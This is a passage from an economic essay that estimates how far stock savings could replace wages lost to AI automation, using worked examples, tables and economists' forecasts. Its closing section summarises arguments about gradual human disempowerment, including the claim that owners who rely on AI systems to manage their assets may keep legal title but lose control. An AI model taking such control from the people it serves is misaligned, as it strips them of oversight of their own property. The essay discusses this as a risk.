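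Even then, pay would not necessarily collapse. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models what happens to labour income when the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks towards nothing. In the model, total pay can avoid collapse if people become productive enough at the tasks they keep, or if investment makes their work valuable enough. Neither the past correlations nor theory alone can therefore establish β for an AI boom.

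### One worker's arithmetic

The formula divides up whatever savings a worker has, but it doesn't say whether they are large enough. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year, has $100,000 in an index fund, and permanently loses half their pay. They plan to withdraw 3.5% of any extra wealth each year, a cautious rate intended to make the money last for decades. Replacing $30,000 a year then takes $30,000 / 0.035, or about $857,000, on top of the original $100,000, which the worker still needs for retirement. The fund must grow to about 9.6 times its size:

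growth needed = 1 + yearly pay lost / (withdrawal rate × savings)

This takes about 35 years at 6.6% a year after inflation, the average return on American shares since 1900, and 24 years at 10%. In January 2026 Vanguard projected much lower returns of 3.9–5.9% a year before inflation for the next ten years, as TEBI's *AI and stock returns* reports. If returns stayed at the top of that range indefinitely and inflation was 2.5%, the worker would wait about 70 years.

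Saving more helps if the job lasts long enough. A worker who added $6,000 a year while still on full pay would reach the target in about 27 years instead of 35, again assuming a 6.6% return. But most of that growth would have happened without AI, and the worker was probably counting on it for old age, so only the part of the gain caused by displacement counts as insurance against it.

The table varies the three main inputs. Market gains are after inflation, and the last three columns show how much of the lost pay the extra wealth would replace at a 3.5% withdrawal rate.

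| Savings | Yearly pay lost | Growth needed to replace all of it | Market rises 50% | Market doubles | Market rises fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $30,000 | 87-fold | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| $100,000 | $12,000 | 4.4-fold | 15% | 29% | 117% |
| $100,000 | $30,000 | 9.6-fold | 6% | 12% | 47% |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | 18-fold | 3% | 6% | 23% |
| $500,000 | $30,000 | 2.7-fold | 29% | 58% | 233% |

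To replace the lost pay, a typical saver would need a market gain far larger than any in the models described earlier. In Chen's baseline, the whole market returns 63% in the year of an AI singularity, which would give the worker with $100,000 about $2,200 a year, or 7% of the lost pay. For someone with $500,000, a doubling of the market would cover more than half of the same loss.

The 3.5% rate overstates how much someone close to retirement needs, because they don't have to replace their pay forever. A worker who is 47 and would have retired at 67 needs $30,000 a year for twenty years. About $426,000 is enough if the money earns 3.5% a year after inflation and the worker spends all of it by 67. The fund would then have to grow 5.3-fold instead of 9.6-fold. That is still a lot of growth, and the calculation leaves out the smaller pension that lower earnings would bring.

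### A fall in labour's share of national income

The same arithmetic applies to groups of people. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked for forecasts of the American economy, both overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%, which looks low given AI's progress since the survey closed.

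| | Recent figure | Economists, 2050, overall | Economists, 2050, rapid AI | AI experts, 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Wealth held by richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

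Karger and colleagues calculate from the growth forecasts that the economy in 2050 would produce $54.7 trillion a year under rapid progress and $43.7 trillion in the overall forecast. If labour received 45% of the $54.7 trillion, workers would get about $5.7 trillion a year, or 19%, less than they would at today's share of 55.5%.

Suppose the less wealthy half of households earns 25% of all pay and owns 1% of shares (the shareholding figure roughly matches Federal Reserve data). They would lose about $1.4 trillion a year in pay. Even if all of the $5.7 trillion in lost pay became profit at listed companies and went to American shareholders, they would get back only $57 billion, or 4% of their loss. If half of it went to tax, private companies and foreign owners, they would get back 2%. A group breaks even only if its share of the extra profits is at least as large as its share of the lost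 pay. The richest tenth would easily meet that condition, since it owns most of the shares.

But their pay would not necessarily be lower than it is now. Total pay would be about $24.6 trillion under rapid progress, compared with $21.9 trillion in the overall forecast, because workers would receive 45% of a much larger economy instead of 50% of a smaller one. The economists also expect the median household to earn more under rapid progress. On their central forecast, the average worker would miss part of the gain but would not need shares to avoid becoming poorer.

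People who lose their jobs altogether would fare worse than the averages suggest. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would take about 10 million people out of the labour force by 2050 in the rapid scenario, and each of them would lose all of their pay instead of 19% of it. The economists were also very unsure, and their combined forecasts for that scenario put anywhere from about 45% to 65% of adults in the labour force, leaving out the most extreme tenth at each end. At 45%, tens of millions of people would have stopped working.

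Under this forecast, if profits are about 10% of output and companies gained the whole 10.5 percentage points, profits would roughly double as a share of the economy. If share prices doubled too, the worker with $100,000 in savings would gain $3,500 a year. A 19% pay cut would cost the same worker about $11,300, so the gain would replace just under a third of the lost pay. This is the favourable case, in which the loss is moderate and the whole transfer goes to listed companies.

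### What could break the hedge

A worker who loses their job before the market rises could have no shares left when it does. If the worker in the example takes $30,000 out of the $100,000 fund at the start of each year, and the rest grows 6.6% a year, the fund runs out early in the fourth year. They would then gain nothing from a tenfold rise in the fifth year. American savers who withdraw from a retirement account before age 59½ also usually owe a 10% penalty on top of income tax, which empties the account faster.

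*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models households that lose pay when they have few savings and little ability to borrow, so they have to cut spending sharply. A worker can reduce this risk by keeping a year or two of expenses in cash, but that leaves less in shares. Forced share sales by such households would mainly hurt the sellers. They would probably not push down the whole market, because these households own so little of it.

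An index fund might also gain much less than the owners of AI, because private companies could earn much of the new profit while some companies in the fund lose business to AI. If the fund rose only 10%, the worker with $100,000 could withdraw an extra $350 a year, about 1% of the lost pay.

Governments that lose tax revenue from wages would probably tax profits more. Spencer Bastani and Daniel Waldenström, whose work Karger and colleagues review, conclude that taxes on capital become more important as there is less labour income to tax. If pre-tax profits doubled and the tax rate rose from 21% to 60%, shareholders would keep 40 cents of each dollar of profit instead of 79, so after-tax profits would be about the same as before. If governments seized companies, shareholders would be left with nothing, as happened in Russia and China.

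Higher taxes don't have to leave the worker worse off, though, because the government could return the money. Karger and colleagues asked economists and the public about a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, paid for by a 15% tax on goods and services. It would replace 40% of the example worker's lost $30,000, before counting the new tax's effect on prices. The worker would need another $343,000 in shares to draw the same income. About 37% of the economists supported the policy and 38% opposed it, while 48% of the public supported it. A tax that destroys the hedge but pays for transfers could be very good for a worker with few shares, but might not be for one with $500,000 saved.

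Cheaper goods would make the lost pay matter less. If AI cut all prices by 30%, the remaining $30,000 would buy what about $43,000 buys now. The worker's real loss would be $17,000 instead of $30,000, and the fund would have to grow 5.9-fold in real terms instead of 9.6-fold. But prices would not all fall equally. Land doesn't get cheaper to make, and mortgage payments stay the same in dollars when wages and prices fall, so a worker with a large mortgage could have almost the same living costs as before.

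### Whether owning capital will protect people

These calculations all assume that shareholders will still be entitled to part of a company's profits. Writers on AI disagree about how much that entitlement will be worth once AI can do nearly all human work.

Rudolf Laine argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that people with little money can now get ahead by selling their talent, starting companies or working unusually hard. People with money have to hire talented people, who are hard to find and don't always do what they are told. If AI supplies the talent, people with money can buy results directly, and people without it lose the main thing they had to offer. The distribution of wealth at that point could last for a very long time. Laine presents this as a danger to society, but it is also a reason for an individual worker to own capital beforehand.

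Philip Trammell (one of Karger's co-authors) and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel make a related case in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). In the past, when owners accumulated more machines and buildings, workers became relatively scarcer, so wages rose and the return on capital fell. This limited the owners' share of the economy. If machines can replace workers completely, that limit disappears, and people who save most of their income will own a growing share of all wealth. Trammell and Patel therefore favour taxing capital.

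Their argument is only partly encouraging for a small shareholder. Suppose everyone earns 6% a year on their shares. If a displaced worker lives on 3.5% of their fund each year, it grows by 2.5%, while the fortune of a billionaire who spends 0.5% grows by 5.5%. After fifty years, the billionaire's fortune has grown about four times as much as the worker's fund. The worker is still better off than someone with no shares, but owns a shrinking fraction of the economy.

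The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) that owning capital will not keep people secure. Millidge compares human owners to Europe's landed aristocrats, who held much of the wealth when industrialisation began but lost their position to people who understood the new economy better. Owners who depend on AI systems to manage all their assets may keep legal title to them but lose control of them.

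*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends this to politics. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, a government could ignore its citizens with little harm to itself. Their loss of influence would also weaken the laws that protect their property, so shares would be least reliable when people had nothing else to live on.

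The richest people also hold their wealth as shares, so they would probably want courts to go on protecting shareholders, but courts could protect large owners without protecting small ones. Founders already control companies such as Meta through shares with extra votes. A controlling owner could move profits into a private company or issue new shares cheaply to allies. Small shareholders rely on regulators and judges to prevent this, and a public that had lost its political influence would find it hard to make them act.

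The aristocrats' decline took generations, and many of their families stayed rich the whole time. A worker displaced in 2035 would care mostly about the next thirty years, when ordinary property law might well hold. Over that period, Millidge's argument is less of a concern than the low savings in the table, which may leave workers with too little in shares to replace their pay. The argument still counts against relying on shares alone, because a worker's vote helps protect both their property and any transfers they may need.
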